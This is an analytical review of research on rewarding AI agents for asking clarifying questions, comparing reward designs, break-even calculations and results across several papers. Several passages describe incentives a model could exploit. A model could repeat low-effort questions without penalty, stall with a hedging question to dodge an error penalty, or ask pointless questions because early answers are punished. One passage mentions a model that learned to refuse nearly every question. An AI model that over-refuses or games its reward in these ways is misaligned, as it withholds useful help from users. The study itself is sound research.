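On the software task, adding the effort reward raised the effort score by 45 points without the preference reward and by 38 points with it. The task score hardly changed, so the agent could leave out most of its burdensome questions and still find the right functions about as often. Sun and colleagues argue that better questions improve the task score. The score rose by 1 to 4 points in three of the four comparisons, but fell by 1 point on the software task without the preference reward.

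This also helps show whether the lost good questions mattered. A low-effort question is one the user can answer from the complete instructions, but the agent may not need the answer. If an agent that asks far fewer of these questions does just as well at the task, many of them were probably unnecessary.

The effort reward had a much smaller effect on the research task, where it raised the effort score by only 8 points without the preference reward and by 3 points with it. Clipping is a plausible reason, because even the best agent answered only about 27% of the research questions correctly, and when an answer was wrong, the penalties could take away no more than the bonus. The two tasks also differ in other ways, so settling whether clipping is the cause would require an experiment without it.

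Training on the task reward alone barely changed the effort score, which fell 1 point on software and rose 2 on research. The training may still have taught over-asking, because the score also falls when an agent gives a wrong answer to a vague request without asking anything. Such a session reasonably counts as high effort, since the user then has to find and correct the mistake. An agent that stops making these mistakes but starts asking burdensome questions can therefore end up with the same score as before.

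The rule also favors asking. On a vague request, an agent that asks one easy question first gets credit even if its answer is wrong, while an agent that doesn't ask gets credit only if it is right. In terms of the break-even rule, this score deducts nothing for an easy question. The untrained agent asked on only half of the vague software tasks, so wrong answers given without asking probably account for a good part of its low score, and some of PPP's improvement comes from asking on more tasks rather than asking better questions. The rule doesn't affect the question counts, so they are the stronger evidence that the penalties reduce over-asking.

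*Reasoning While Asking* (2026) makes a similar comparison outside coding. It trains models on math conversations with a simulated user, rewarding both helpfulness and efficiency. The version rewarded only for helpfulness took the most turns, 2.63 on average, which the paper describes as a tendency to over-ask.

### Vague and precise requests

After PPP training, the agent asked questions on 100% of vague software requests, up from 50%, and on 85% of vague research requests, up from 51%. It seldom asked questions when given the original, precise requests. CollabLLM did worse because it began to ask about clear questions more often as it learned to ask about ambiguous ones.

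One reason may be that PPP's training included some complete requests. Each task appeared thirteen times, twelve times in a vague version and once in the precise one. The precise versions were few, but they still influenced training through the effort grades. When the agent already has the complete instructions, anything it still doesn't know is outside them, so a question about it will be graded medium or high effort. CollabLLM's length penalty, by contrast, was the same for equally long questions whether the request was clear or unclear.

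The one exception is when an agent with the complete instructions asks about something they already state. The question counts as low effort because its answer is in the instructions, so the reward does not penalize it. The agent gains nothing from the answer, which may be enough to keep such questions rare.

Sun and colleagues also tested the agent they had trained to locate bugs on the harder task of fixing them, and it again learned to ask. On 100 tasks with vague requests, its success rate rose from 29% to about 36% over the course of training, and its average number of questions rose from 0.1 to 1.8, most of them requiring little effort from the user. On the precise versions of the tasks, success fell slightly, from 55.8% to about 53%. With so few tasks, this fall could easily be chance, but the lack of improvement suggests that the gain on vague requests came from asking questions rather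 than from better programming.

### What programmers thought of the questions

Sun and colleagues also tested the agent with 33 programmers in 300 sessions. It asked at least one question in 98% of its sessions, compared with 35% for a baseline agent. Participants judged the number of questions about right in 79% of cases. This is a good result for an agent that almost always asks, and it suggests that the low question counts in simulation were not just a product of the simulated user's grading.

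The results on question quality were less convincing. The agent asked more high-effort questions than the baselines, even though its training had penalized these questions most heavily. Some of this is expected, because an agent that asks in nearly every session has many more chances to ask a high-effort question than one that asks in a third of them. But participants also complained that the questions were generic, that the agent repeated itself, and that it sometimes got stuck in a loop.

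The definition of low effort allows all of these faults. For example, an agent might respond to a programmer's two-page bug report by asking, "Could you tell me more about the problem?" The simulated user can grade this question as low effort because the report contains the answer, but the programmer has to decide which parts of the report matter and summarize them. If the agent then asks for the error message twice, the second request also counts as low effort because the message is in the report. The agent can keep repeating such questions without penalty and still receive the bonus at the end of the run.

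The effort score has the same gap, because a session's grade depends only on its most burdensome question. Even a small penalty that rose with the number of questions would have given the agent a reason to stop asking.

In effect, the simulated user grades where the answer is located. This is a reasonable stand-in for effort when the user is a language model, which can reread the whole report in an instant. But a person needs time to understand the agent's question and find the right line in the report.

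The grades also depend on which model plays the user. Sun and colleagues ran the trained agent on the software task with five different simulated users. The task score stayed between 54.7 and 58.1, which they take as a sign that the agent is robust. But the effort score ranged from 74.9 with GPT-4o to 89.5 with GPT-5. A stronger model may understand the questions better and so be able to answer more of them. Since changing the simulated user can move the effort score by almost 15 points with the same agent, it would be unwise to read the score as a measure of what people experience.

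Unlike ordinary users, the programmers could see the full description of the problem and the reference fix, the code change that solved it. Someone who reports a bug usually knows what went wrong on their screen but not which function is at fault. The programmers could answer technical questions that the person who reported the bug could not, and could steer the agent towards the right part of the code. This makes k, the chance in the break-even rule that the user knows the answer, unusually high. Real users would probably find more of the questions hard to answer, and might be less content with how many there were.

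The reference fix also made it easy for participants to see when a question was irrelevant, so they may have judged the questions more strictly than usual. This could explain some of the complaints about generic questions. It is less likely to explain the complaints about repetition, since people don't need a reference fix to notice that they have already answered a question.

### Rewarding the most useful questions

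*Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, ICML 2026) trains CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters, to ask useful questions about vague bug reports, with no explicit penalty for asking. CLARITI is separate from the coding agent. It writes all its questions at once, a simulated user answers them, and the agent then starts work with the answers. The agent runs on Seed-OSS-36B, the same model that Sun and colleagues trained, but it isn't trained here, so any change in success comes from the questions.

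Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed different kinds of information from bug reports to find out which missing facts matter most, then ran the agent on 700 of the altered reports. Its success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. They estimated the importance of each kind of information using Shapley values, which divide the credit for an outcome among its contributing factors. Error messages and other descriptions of the failure ranked highest, followed by details of how to implement the fix. The margins of error overlap, and the researchers treat the order as a trend rather than an established ranking.

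The reward for a set of questions is the average of four scores, each between 0 and 1:

- Non-redundancy is the share of questions whose answers are not already in the vague report.
- Diversity is the share of questions that do not resemble each other or the questions the model asks about other reports.
- Answerability is the share of questions that the complete report answers.
- Relevance is the average importance of the kinds of information that the questions ask for.

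The model has to pass the tests in this order. For example, if more than half of the questions are redundant, the set earns no credit on the later tests. The order matters because the complete report contains everything in the vague one, so a redundant question is always answerable. PPP's grades don't check for redundancy, so PPP counts a question about something the user has already stated as low effort for the user.

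None of the four scores includes a penalty per question, but averaging creates an indirect one. If a set has two answerable questions and the model adds an unanswerable one, answerability falls from 1 to 0.67 and the total reward falls by 0.08. If the set already has nine answerable questions, the same addition lowers the reward by only 0.025, so the penalty is weakest when the user already has the most to answer. Adding a question exactly as good as the rest doesn't lower the reward at all, so ten equally good questions, if they are different enough, get the same reward as one.

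The main test used 250 vague bug reports:

| Questions from | Bugs fixed | Questions per report | Answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 33.9% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 36.9% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37.3% |
| Complete report, no questions | 41.6% | 0 | – |

CLARITI's questions recovered about three-quarters of the success lost to missing information. They led to three more fixed bugs than GPT-5's questions, which is effectively a tie, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer. This is good evidence that many of GPT-5's questions were unnecessary. In a separate analysis of GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano, Vijayvargiya and colleagues also found that success levels off as the number of questions increases, while the share of answerable questions declines.

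But CLARITI's questions were not much more answerable than GPT-5's. Of its three questions per report, only about 1.1 asked for something that was missing from the vague report and present in the complete one. GPT-5 asked about 1.9 such questions and 3.2 others. CLARITI therefore asked about 1.3 fewer useless questions, but also 0.8 fewer answerable ones. It made up for this by asking about more important things, with 26% of its questions about the error itself, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. The user would still have to say "I don't know" to many of the remaining questions, and Sun and colleagues' grades would deduct 0.1 for each.

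PPP's agent did far better by PPP's own measure, with 93% of its questions rated good. The two figures come from different judges and tests, but the timing of the questions probably contributes to the gap too. PPP's agent can read the code, try to reproduce the bug and ask only when it gets stuck, whereas CLARITI has to guess in advance what the coding agent will need.

The ablations are harder to interpret:

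| Training | Bugs fixed | Questions per report | Answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples only | 24.2% | 1.5 | 38.2% |
| Without the answerability score | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34.1% |
| Without the relevance score | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39.0% |
| All four scores | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37.3% |

CLARITI lost nearly all of its benefit when the answerability score was removed. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by filling the coding agent's context with useless text, but their numbers don't fit this well. The version without the answerability score asked about 1.6 unanswerable questions per report, while the full version asked 1.9 and fixed about 50% more bugs. The versions without answerability and without relevance obtained about the same number of useful answers, around 0.9 per report, but one fixed 24% of the bugs and the other 32%. Either the answers differed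 in value in ways these scores don't measure, or a single training run per version is too noisy for such comparisons.

Reinforcement learning doubled the number of questions, from 1.5 after supervised training to 3.0, and success also rose. The supervised model asked too few questions for this task, so it had to learn to ask more, much as PPP's model did. No version was trained with an explicit penalty per question, which might have reduced the number of questions without losing any fixes.

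CLARITI can also refrain from asking questions. On one report about a plotting library, GPT-5 Nano asked only redundant questions and GPT-5 asked only unanswerable ones, while CLARITI asked none. Vijayvargiya and colleagues regard this as a by-product of penalizing bad questions, since the reward doesn't directly train the model to stay silent. Every report in the main test had some information missing, so it is unknown how often CLARITI would stay silent when a report is complete.

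## Free allowances and stated prices: a household robot and an adjustable assistant

A designer can allow a few questions for free and penalize the rest, or state a penalty for every question and let the model judge which are worth asking. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) trained a simulated household robot with a free allowance. The robot asked about two and a half times as many questions as its tasks required, even when the allowance covered only the required ones. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant that reads the penalty per question in its prompt. The assistant asked questions in 55% of conversations when there was no penalty and in 18% when the penalty was high, but it often chose the wrong questions to drop.

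### A robot with a question budget

In the robot's task, called Ask-to-Act, a user says "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table" in a home that contains several cups. The robot sees only what its camera shows, so it has to look around for the cups and then find out which one the user means. It can ask only yes-or-no questions about an object's appearance, location or size, and the answers come from a language model that has been told which cup is right. Each task has a minimum number of questions, K, needed to identify the object.

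At each step, the robot's reward is

r = 10 × success + 2.5 × subgoal + u − 0.05 × excess − 0.01.

Success, subgoal and excess are each 1 or 0. A subgoal is an intermediate step, such as picking up the right cup. The term u rewards useful questions and adds up to 1 over a task, so if the task needs three questions, each scores 0.33 and any later ones score 0. A language model with full information about the scene identifies the useful questions beforehand. Excess is 1 when the robot asks a question beyond its budget.

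The penalty of 0.05 is so small that it takes two hundred questions beyond the budget to cancel the reward of 10 for one correct delivery. The training also discounts later rewards by 1% per step, so a question that delays a correct delivery reduces its value by up to 0.1, twice the penalty itself. If we add the 0.01 penalty for the step and ignore subgoals, an extra question is worth asking when it raises the chance of success by about 1.6 percentage points. At that threshold, the robot would ask about sixty extra questions to avoid bringing one wrong cup, and few people would want to answer that many.

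Ramrakhya and colleagues tested the robot in homes it had not seen, and also on new kinds of task that need more questions than the training tasks. The ratio in this table is the number of questions asked divided by the number needed.

| Robot | Success, new homes | Ratio | Success, new tasks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks an object at random | 37.3% | – | 23.7% | – |
| Trained without questions | 33.7% | 0 | 22.4% | 0 |
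| Rewarded for success only | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Rewarded for subgoals | 34.9% | 3.8 | 16.5% | 2.9 |
| Trained to copy example runs | 48.2% | 1.5 | 34.1% | 0.8 |
| Full reward, budget of K | 89.8% | 2.6 | 65.2% | 2.5 |

The simpler rewards failed in opposite ways. When only success was rewarded, the robot never completed a task and never asked anything, probably because it got through the whole sequence by chance too rarely to learn from it. When subgoals were rewarded but good questions earned nothing directly, it asked nearly four times as many questions as it needed and did no better than a robot that picked an object at random. This is a clear case of over-asking, since the user answered all those questions without benefit.

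With the full reward, the robot learned to ask useful questions but still asked far too many. Some training tasks involve only two objects of different colors, where one question is always enough, so unlucky yes-or-no answers alone can't explain a ratio of 2.6.

The surplus questions are also unevenly spread across runs. Ramrakhya and colleagues report an efficiency score that gives a successful run 1 if the robot asked exactly the right number of relevant questions and no others, and at most 0.5 otherwise. In new homes, this score averaged 63.2% against a success rate of 89.8%, so at least four in ten successful runs must have had exactly the right questions. The remaining runs must then have averaged at least three and a half times the necessary number. On the new tasks, some runs contained between 10 and 15 questions. Success fell as the number of questions rose to 10 and then recovered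 somewhat. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the robot can eventually resolve the ambiguity by asking many more questions than it needs. Fifteen surplus questions incur only 0.75 in penalties, so a robot that has lost track has a strong incentive to keep asking.

Ramrakhya and colleagues then trained robots with budgets of K+1, K+2 and K+4 questions, because some users would accept more failures in return for fewer questions. Robots with larger budgets succeeded more often, including on the new kinds of task, but they also asked more questions relative to the number needed. Some of the extra questions therefore helped. The robots run on a model with only half a billion parameters, and a further question may catch a mistake about what they saw or what the user meant.

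### Why a robot spends its allowance

The robots asked more questions when the budget rose from K to K+4, even though the increase removes at most 0.20 in penalties from a task worth more than 10. A question within the budget has no penalty except the time it takes, so it is worth asking if it raises the chance of success by about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for a question over the budget. For example, suppose one question has left the robot 98.7% sure which cup the user wants, and a second would remove the remaining doubt. The robot should fetch the cup if its budget is one question, but ask again if its budget is two. It gains nothing by saving a question, because unused questions earn no reward and don't carry over to the next task.

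The allowance also depends on knowing K. K is available in the simulator because a language model has already analyzed the scene and the user's wish, but nobody could supply it in a real home. In practice, many different tasks would have to share the same allowance. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), which imposes such limits on finished models, found that a single question preserves 93% of the benefit of asking in online shopping but only 20 to 35% in other domains.

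*PACT* (2026), another project on robot helpers, trains one of its versions with a price c for each question and applies a daily budget only when the robot is in use. Training therefore never offers free questions. The robot earns 1 for acting correctly without asking and −1 for acting when it should have asked. A necessary question earns 1 − c and an unnecessary one earns −c. If w is the chance that a question is necessary, asking earns w − c on average and acting earns 1 − 2w, so asking pays when

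w > (1 + c) / 3.

Even at c = 0, the robot should ask only if its own choice has more than a one-in-three chance of being wrong. Under the simple break-even rule from earlier, a free question is worth asking whenever there is any doubt, but here an unnecessary question forfeits the point the robot would have earned by acting alone. This strongly discourages over-asking, though it may go too far, because a robot that expects to be wrong 30% of the time would also act without asking.

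### A price in the prompt

Berant and colleagues leave the amount of asking open until the assistant is in use. Its prompt contains two prices, α for each clarifying question and β for each word of the final answer, and training teaches it to maximize

R = accuracy − α × questions − β × words.

They call this cost-penalized accuracy. Accuracy is the overlap between the final answer and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100. During training, the penalty for each question, α, is 0, 2 or 20, so a question loses the model at most a fifth of a perfect score. The penalty for each word is 0.1, 0.7 or 5.

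The assistant can answer under the most likely reading, list the answers for several readings, or ask a question. After one question, it has to give an answer or a list. The price on words matters because the assistant can give a list instead of asking a question. A list suits someone at a large screen who dislikes long conversations, but is tedious for someone listening in a car.

One of the examples in the assistant's instructions asks in what year the first Harry Potter came out, without specifying the book or the film. Suppose that both readings are equally likely, that the assistant knows both dates, and that a list of the two takes 15 words. With β = 0.7, the three moves earn the following on average:

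| Move | Calculation | α = 2 | α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer for the book | 50 − 0.7 | 49.3 | 49.3 |
| Ask, then answer | 100 − α − 0.7 | 97.3 | 79.3 |
| List both dates | 100 − 15 × 0.7 | 89.5 | 89.5 |

The assistant should ask when the price of a question is low and list both dates when it is high. If the price per word is 5, the list earns only 25, and asking is best at both question prices. Guessing becomes best when one reading is much more likely than the other. If nine in ten people mean the book, and the question and word prices are both at their highest, guessing earns 85 and asking earns 75.

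### Training by self-play

Two copies of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, talk to each other. One plays the user and never changes. It receives a question and one of the question's possible meanings. The other copy is the assistant, which receives the question and a random pair of prices. For each question, the researchers:

1. generate 192 conversations, discard those with very poor answers, and sort the rest by price;
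2. average the reward of each course of action over all the meanings of the question;
3. pick the course of action with the highest average and, for each meaning, fine-tune the assistant on the best conversation that followed it.

They go through this cycle three times, using the newly trained assistant to generate the next set of conversations.

The averaging prevents the assistant from learning to rely on lucky guesses. If the user means the book and the assistant guesses the book, that conversation earns 99.3, more than any conversation that includes a question when questions reduce the score. An assistant trained on the single best conversation would therefore learn to guess. The same guess earns only 49.3 when averaged over both meanings. After one round of training on factual questions, the assistant scored 2.0 on the ambiguous ones with averaging and −11.5 without it. On financial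 questions, averaging made only a small difference, with scores of 45.8 with it and 44.8 without it.

Discarding poor answers may have the opposite effect. It removed 66% of the conversations about factual questions in the first round, presumably including failed guesses. Guessing will look safer than it is unless the averages count the missing meanings as failures.

### Results on two sets of questions

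Berant and colleagues tested the assistant on AmbigQA, which has factual questions that it must answer from memory, and PACIFIC, which has questions about financial documents that only the assistant can see. Two-thirds of the AmbigQA questions and half of the PACIFIC questions are ambiguous. The comparisons include the same model with only a prompt that states the prices, a version of that prompt that tells it to estimate each move's reward first, and the untrained model forced to answer immediately. The table gives averages over all the prices.

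| Test | Assistant | Reward, ambiguous | Reward, clear | Asks, ambiguous | Asks, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Prompted | −34.5 | −15.0 | 66.8% | 64.8% |
| AmbigQA | Prompted to estimate | −20.1 | −5.0 | 53.9% | 48.3% |
| AmbigQA | Always answers | 1.3 | 26.7 | 0% | 0% |
| AmbigQA | Trained | 6.6 | 31.4 | 40.3% | 26.5% |
| PACIFIC | Prompted | 11.5 | 42.4 | 18.0% | 4.8% |
| PACIFIC | Prompted to estimate | 33.0 | 52.1 | 16.5% | 4.9% |
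| PACIFIC | Always answers | 42.4 | 56.9 | 0% | 0% |
| PACIFIC | Trained | 54.3 | 65.7 | 42.9% | 20.6% |

The trained assistant earned the highest reward in every column. The prompted versions earned less than the model that always answered, so telling an untrained model the prices was worse than forbidding it to ask. Long lists of answers caused much of the shortfall. The prompted model listed several answers in 64% of the conversations about ambiguous AmbigQA questions, and at 5 points a word, the penalty for a twenty-word list cancels out the reward for a perfect answer.

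On AmbigQA, much of the improvement has little to do with asking. A version fine-tuned only on good direct answers scored 31.0 on clear questions, about the same as the fully trained assistant, and 3.6 on ambiguous ones. Asking can't help much on this dataset because the model often can't answer correctly even when the question's meaning is clear. When the researchers forced the untrained model to ask every time, its accuracy on ambiguous questions rose by only 2 points, compared with 10 on PACIFIC, where the answer is in the document. Always asking also lowered accuracy on clear questions by about 4 points on AmbigQA and 3 on PACIFIC, not counting the penalty for asking.

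The training also improved the questions. In one PACIFIC example, the user asks in which year an item was below 100 million, and the table lists that item under two categories. The trained assistant asks which category the user means and then gives the right year. The prompted model asks what the user means by "less than 100 million", gets a reply that doesn't help and gives the wrong year.

The trained assistant asked about 26% of clear AmbigQA questions and 21% of clear PACIFIC ones, not far below CollabLLM's 28% on clear questions about stories. But in a third of these conversations, α was 0, so asking carried no penalty. Berant and colleagues also calculated which course of action would have received the highest reward in hindsight, and it included a question for 20% of clear AmbigQA items and 16% of clear PACIFIC ones. When α = 0, small chance differences in accuracy probably decide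 whether asking a useless question gets the highest reward. The objective therefore allows most of this asking at the penalties used, and only the remaining 5 or 6 percentage points look like a failure of training.

The price changed how often the assistant asked. These are the shares of AmbigQA conversations with a clarifying question:

| Assistant | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 23.6% | 34.2% | 49.6% |
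| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 33.9% | 29.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 54.8% | 42.7% | 18.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often as the stated price of a question rose. Its successor adjusted in the right direction but still listed several answers in 58% of conversations at the highest price per word. The trained assistant reduced such lists from 29% of conversations to 9% as the price per word rose from 0.1 to 5. Gemini improved so much in one generation without special training that newer models may well need less of it.

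An assistant can ask the right number of questions on average and still drop the wrong ones. To test for this, Berant and colleagues looked at cases where raising α from 0 to 20 changes whether a question is worthwhile. The assistant made the right change in 62% of these cases on PACIFIC and 45% on AmbigQA, and of all the changes it made, 58% and 49% were right. It did much worse with the price of words, adjusting correctly in only 14% and 9% of the cases where it should have changed whether to give a list.

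Berant and colleagues also tried prices that the assistant had not seen in training. Its rates of asking and listing fell between those for the neighboring prices it had seen. This suggests that the assistant learned a scale rather than three separate settings, so a user could choose a price in between. The evidence is weaker for prices far above 20, and for conversations with several questions, because training allowed only one question.

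### Charging for repetition

A penalty per question treats a repeated question the same as a new one, although repetition annoyed users of both PPP and CollabLLM. *IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) penalizes repetition directly. It trains a model to question users before a research agent starts a search, which can take half an hour and can produce a useless report if the agent has misunderstood the request.

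The model earns up to 2 points for a question close to something the user wants and has not yet mentioned, and 1 more for asking a single question at a time. In the second stage of training, it talks to a simulated user, and software compares each question with the conversation so far and with the user's hidden wishes. If the question is too similar to an earlier one, or too far from all the wishes, a penalty replaces the 2 points. The penalty grows with the number of earlier offenses. Assuming one question per turn, the published formulas give these rewards:

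| Offense | Repeated question | Off-topic question |
|---|---|---|
| First | −3 | No penalty |
| Second | −7 | −1 |
| Third | −11 | −3 |

The penalty for an off-topic question equals the number of earlier off-topic questions, so the first has no penalty. It still earns little of the possible 2 points because it doesn't resemble anything the user wants.

The penalty's growth may matter less than it appears from the table. Luo and colleagues train with GRPO, which here compares alternative questions at the same point in the same conversation. If one of eight alternatives repeats an earlier question and the other seven are equally good, the repeated question scores about −2.6 after GRPO's usual scaling, whether its reward was −3 or −11. The increase has an effect only when the other alternatives are not equally good, for instance when some are off topic.

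Removing the penalty for repetition made the model worse. With the penalty, 36% of the model's questions matched something the user wanted, and they uncovered 27% of those wishes. Without it, these figures fell to 13% and 16%, and the quality score of the final reports fell from 43.7 to 42.0. A model that never practiced with the simulated user did better than the one trained without the penalty, scoring 23%, 20% and 42.9, so practice without the penalty seems to have taught the model to ask worse questions.

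IntentRL doesn't penalize the number of questions, because every conversation lasts a fixed number of turns. Luo and colleagues chose nine because the reports improved up to that point and were worse at twelve. The user answers at least nine questions, nearly two-thirds of which match nothing they want, and even someone who has already explained everything must answer that many. The repetition penalty improves how the model uses those turns but can't make it stop early.

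### Who sets the price

Ask-to-Act sets the budget before training, as Sun and colleagues do with their effort penalties. A household that wanted fewer questions would need a robot trained with a different budget. A developer, an employer or the user could adjust Berant and colleagues' assistant just by changing a number in its prompt.

Users probably could not state that number. Choosing α = 20 means being willing to give up 20 points of accuracy to avoid one question, which is roughly one extra wrong answer in every five requests. Most people have never thought about their patience in these terms. They would also have to adjust the number to the stakes, for instance by dividing it by ten when an answer matters ten times as much.

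A budget is easier to state than a price. A person can say that they don't mind about one question per task, and *Proactive Service Agents* shows how a designer can turn such a limit into a shadow price, the price per question that keeps the model within the limit. The designer can find it by raising the price whenever the model asks too much and lowering it whenever the model asks less than the limit allows. If the limit applies to the average over many tasks, the model can ask nothing about clear tasks and several questions about a vague one, which a fixed allowance per task would prevent.

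The designer would have to repeat this for each model, because models can ask at very different rates under the same price. Berant and colleagues trained two smaller models on PACIFIC. When questions were free, Gemma 2 2B asked in 35% of conversations and Qwen 3 4B in 6%. If a company replaced Gemma with Qwen and kept the old price, its assistant could go from asking regularly to hardly ever asking.

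Suppose that a company nevertheless sets a single price for everyone. Being asked a question is as bad for a patient user as losing 2 points of accuracy, and as bad for a busy user as losing 20. The answer would improve accuracy by 10 points, about as much as asking did on PACIFIC's ambiguous questions. The model should therefore ask the patient user, who gains 8 points overall, but not the busy user, who would lose 10. At any price below 10, such as 5, the model asks both users, and the busy user loses those 10 points. At any price above 10, such as the average of 11, it asks neither, and the patient user misses out on the 8 points.

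The conflict arises only when a question is worth between 2 and 20 points. A question worth 30 points is worthwhile for both users and one worth 1 point is worthwhile for neither, so any price between 2 and 20 gives the right result for those questions. A fixed price therefore does the most harm with moderately useful questions. Berant and colleagues suggest inferring each user's price from that user's preferences or feedback, but leave this to future work.

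## Rewards that make asking safer than answering

A model can also learn to ask because the reward penalizes its answers. Most of the rewards described so far gave no points for a wrong answer. The methods in this section subtract points for wrong answers, for early answers, or for answering an ambiguous request without asking a question. The most extreme reward, from AskBench, scores an early correct answer lower than a pointless question followed by a wrong answer. In a related experiment, penalties for errors taught a model to refuse almost every question within ten training steps, but that model could refuse and couldn't ask clarifying questions.

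### What a penalty for errors does to the break-even rule

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 and no answer earns 0, as before, but that a wrong answer now costs L. A model whose best reading is right with probability p earns p − L × (1 − p) on average if it answers at once. If it first asks a question that settles the matter, it still earns 1 − c. Asking is therefore better when

(1 − p) × (1 + L) > c.

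At L = 0 this is the basic break-even rule. As L grows, the doubt needed to justify a question shrinks. With c = 0.05, the thresholds are:

| Cost of a wrong answer, L | Doubt that justifies a question | Ask if p is below | Decline to answer if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.95 | never |
| 1 | 2.5% | 0.975 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.25% | 0.9875 | 0.75 |

A penalty of L = 3 has the same effect on questions as quadrupling the stakes, which may be what the user wants. Someone asking for a drug dose would rather answer one more question than get the wrong figure. The extra questions become over-asking when the penalty exceeds the harm a mistake does. For example, a designer who sets L = 3 for restaurant suggestions trains the model to ask about requests that are already 98% clear.

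The last column is about abstaining, which means declining to answer. Abstaining earns 0 and brings in no new information, so it beats answering only when answering loses points on average, which happens when

p < L / (1 + L).

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls this threshold Chow's, after a 1970 paper on the tradeoff between making errors and rejecting cases. This threshold is much harder to meet than the one for asking. At L = 1, a model that is 80% sure earns 0.60 by answering, 0 by abstaining and 0.95 by asking a question that resolves its uncertainty.

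A hedging question is a way of abstaining in the form of a question. In the earlier solvent example, the model finds two boiling points equally likely and the user can't tell it which is right. Since p is 0.5, with L = 3 an answer earns −1 on average. If the model asks what the figure is for and then has to answer anyway, it earns −1 − c on average. But if the conversation can end on the question, or run out of turns, the model loses only c. A designer can remove this incentive by scoring a missing answer at least as low as a wrong one.

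### AskBench and the early answer

AskBench does score it lower. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) builds the benchmark from exam questions in mathematics, medicine and other subjects. A language model removes or blurs details that the answer depends on and lists what is missing. For instance, a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain becomes "a patient" with chest pain. In a second version, the details stay but the user confidently states something false, which the model being tested has to correct.

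A judge model decides whether each message is a question or an answer. It also plays the user, and reveals a detail only if the model asks for it. In the main tests, the model has three turns and must answer on the last. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO and these scores:

| Turn | Move | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last | Answers, right or wrong | −2.0 |
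| Before the last | Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about some of the list | 0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about the whole list | 1.0 |
| Last | Answers correctly | 1.0 |
| Last | Answers wrongly | −1.0 |
| Last | Is still asking | −2.0 |

Before the last turn, every question scores higher than every answer, because an early answer's score doesn't depend on whether it is correct. Suppose scores are summed across turns and one turn remains after the current one. A model that answers correctly at once gets −2.0. A model that asks a pointless question and then answers correctly gets −0.8 + 1.0 = 0.2. If its later answer is wrong, it gets −1.8, which is still better than −2.0, so the probability p no longer matters and asking scores higher even when the model is certain.

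The score for a useful question also depends on how many missing details the latest question covers, even if the user has already given them. Read literally, the formula gives a model 1.0 for asking about the whole list and another 1.0 for asking about it again. It would also take off 2.0 if a model with three turns learned everything from its first question and answered on the second. However, the model that Zhao and colleagues trained on missing details asked a further question after it had everything in only 3% of the conversations about requests with missing details. Perhaps it usually needed both turns to get the details, or the training code treats an answer after a complete list as final.

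Punishing early answers makes some sense in training, because every training request had something missing. An early correct answer was usually a lucky guess, or the missing detail didn't matter. A check of 50 altered questions found a few where it didn't. But users also send complete requests, which the model should answer immediately, and it had no practice with these in training.

The last-turn scores discourage stalling. An answer on the last turn earns 2p − 1 on average, where p is the chance that it is correct. That is never below −1, while another question earns −2, so the model should answer however unsure it is. This removes the reward for ending on a hedging question, but only on the last turn, and it gives the model no reason to finish sooner. The model also gets no credit for admitting that it doesn't know, so it has to guess even when p = 0.1.

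### What AskBench training changed

These results are for requests with missing details. A question counts as needless if the model asks it after obtaining every detail on the list.

| Model | Correct | Got every detail before answering | Conversations with a needless question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.7% | 12.4% | 0% |
| Qwen, untrained | 33.2% | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen, prompted to ask first | 49.1% | 50.3% | 2.0% |
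| Qwen, trained on missing details | 61.5% | 67.9% | 3.0% |
| Qwen, trained on false claims | 61.7% | 80.7% | 14.1% |

Training on missing details nearly doubled the number of correct answers and added few needless questions. A version trained to imitate example dialogues asked needlessly in 11.1% of conversations, so the penalty of 0.8 for untargeted questions may have helped. Gemini got every detail in one conversation in eight and still answered more than half of the questions correctly, so getting every detail wasn't always necessary.

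Training a model to handle users' false claims worked less well. In conversations where the user had stated something false, the model trained for this case corrected every false claim 89.4% of the time, but it asked a needless question in 46.3% of them and gave the right answer in only 54.8%. The model trained on missing details asked needlessly in 21.0% and was right in 62.8%. Gemini, without such training, asked needlessly in 2.5% and was right in 84.0%.

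This may be because a false claim usually calls for a correction, which doesn't require a question. In one of the paper's examples, a user wrongly believes that the diabetes drug metformin works by stimulating insulin, and asks why it rarely causes low blood sugar. The assistant corrects the mistake, then asks whether the user really meant metformin. The user confirms it, and the assistant answers on the next turn. It could have corrected the claim and answered the question in one message, but the reward penalizes early answers most.

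Zhao and colleagues tested complete requests using IN3, a set of vague and clear tasks for AI agents. Gemini, GPT-4.1 and the untrained Qwen answered every clear task directly, so the tasks can't have been hard to recognize as complete. After training on missing details, Qwen answered 62.5% of them directly, and after training on false claims, 50%. These rates fit a test with only eight clear tasks, so the trained models probably asked questions on three and four of them, respectively. Eight tasks would be too few for a reliable rate. Zhao and colleagues describe the change as a more conservative tendency to ask before answering, and treat it as less important than accuracy.

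Some of their other results suggest that the tendency is limited. On single-turn medical exam questions that were complete, the two trained models chose the right option 93.6% and 99.2% of the time, so they can rarely have asked a question instead. But the instructions in that test may have required an answer, as they do in the last turn of the longer conversations. It would also be remarkable if a model with 7 billion parameters overtook Gemini, which got 94.3%, after learning to correct false claims. Someone should replicate that result before relying on it.

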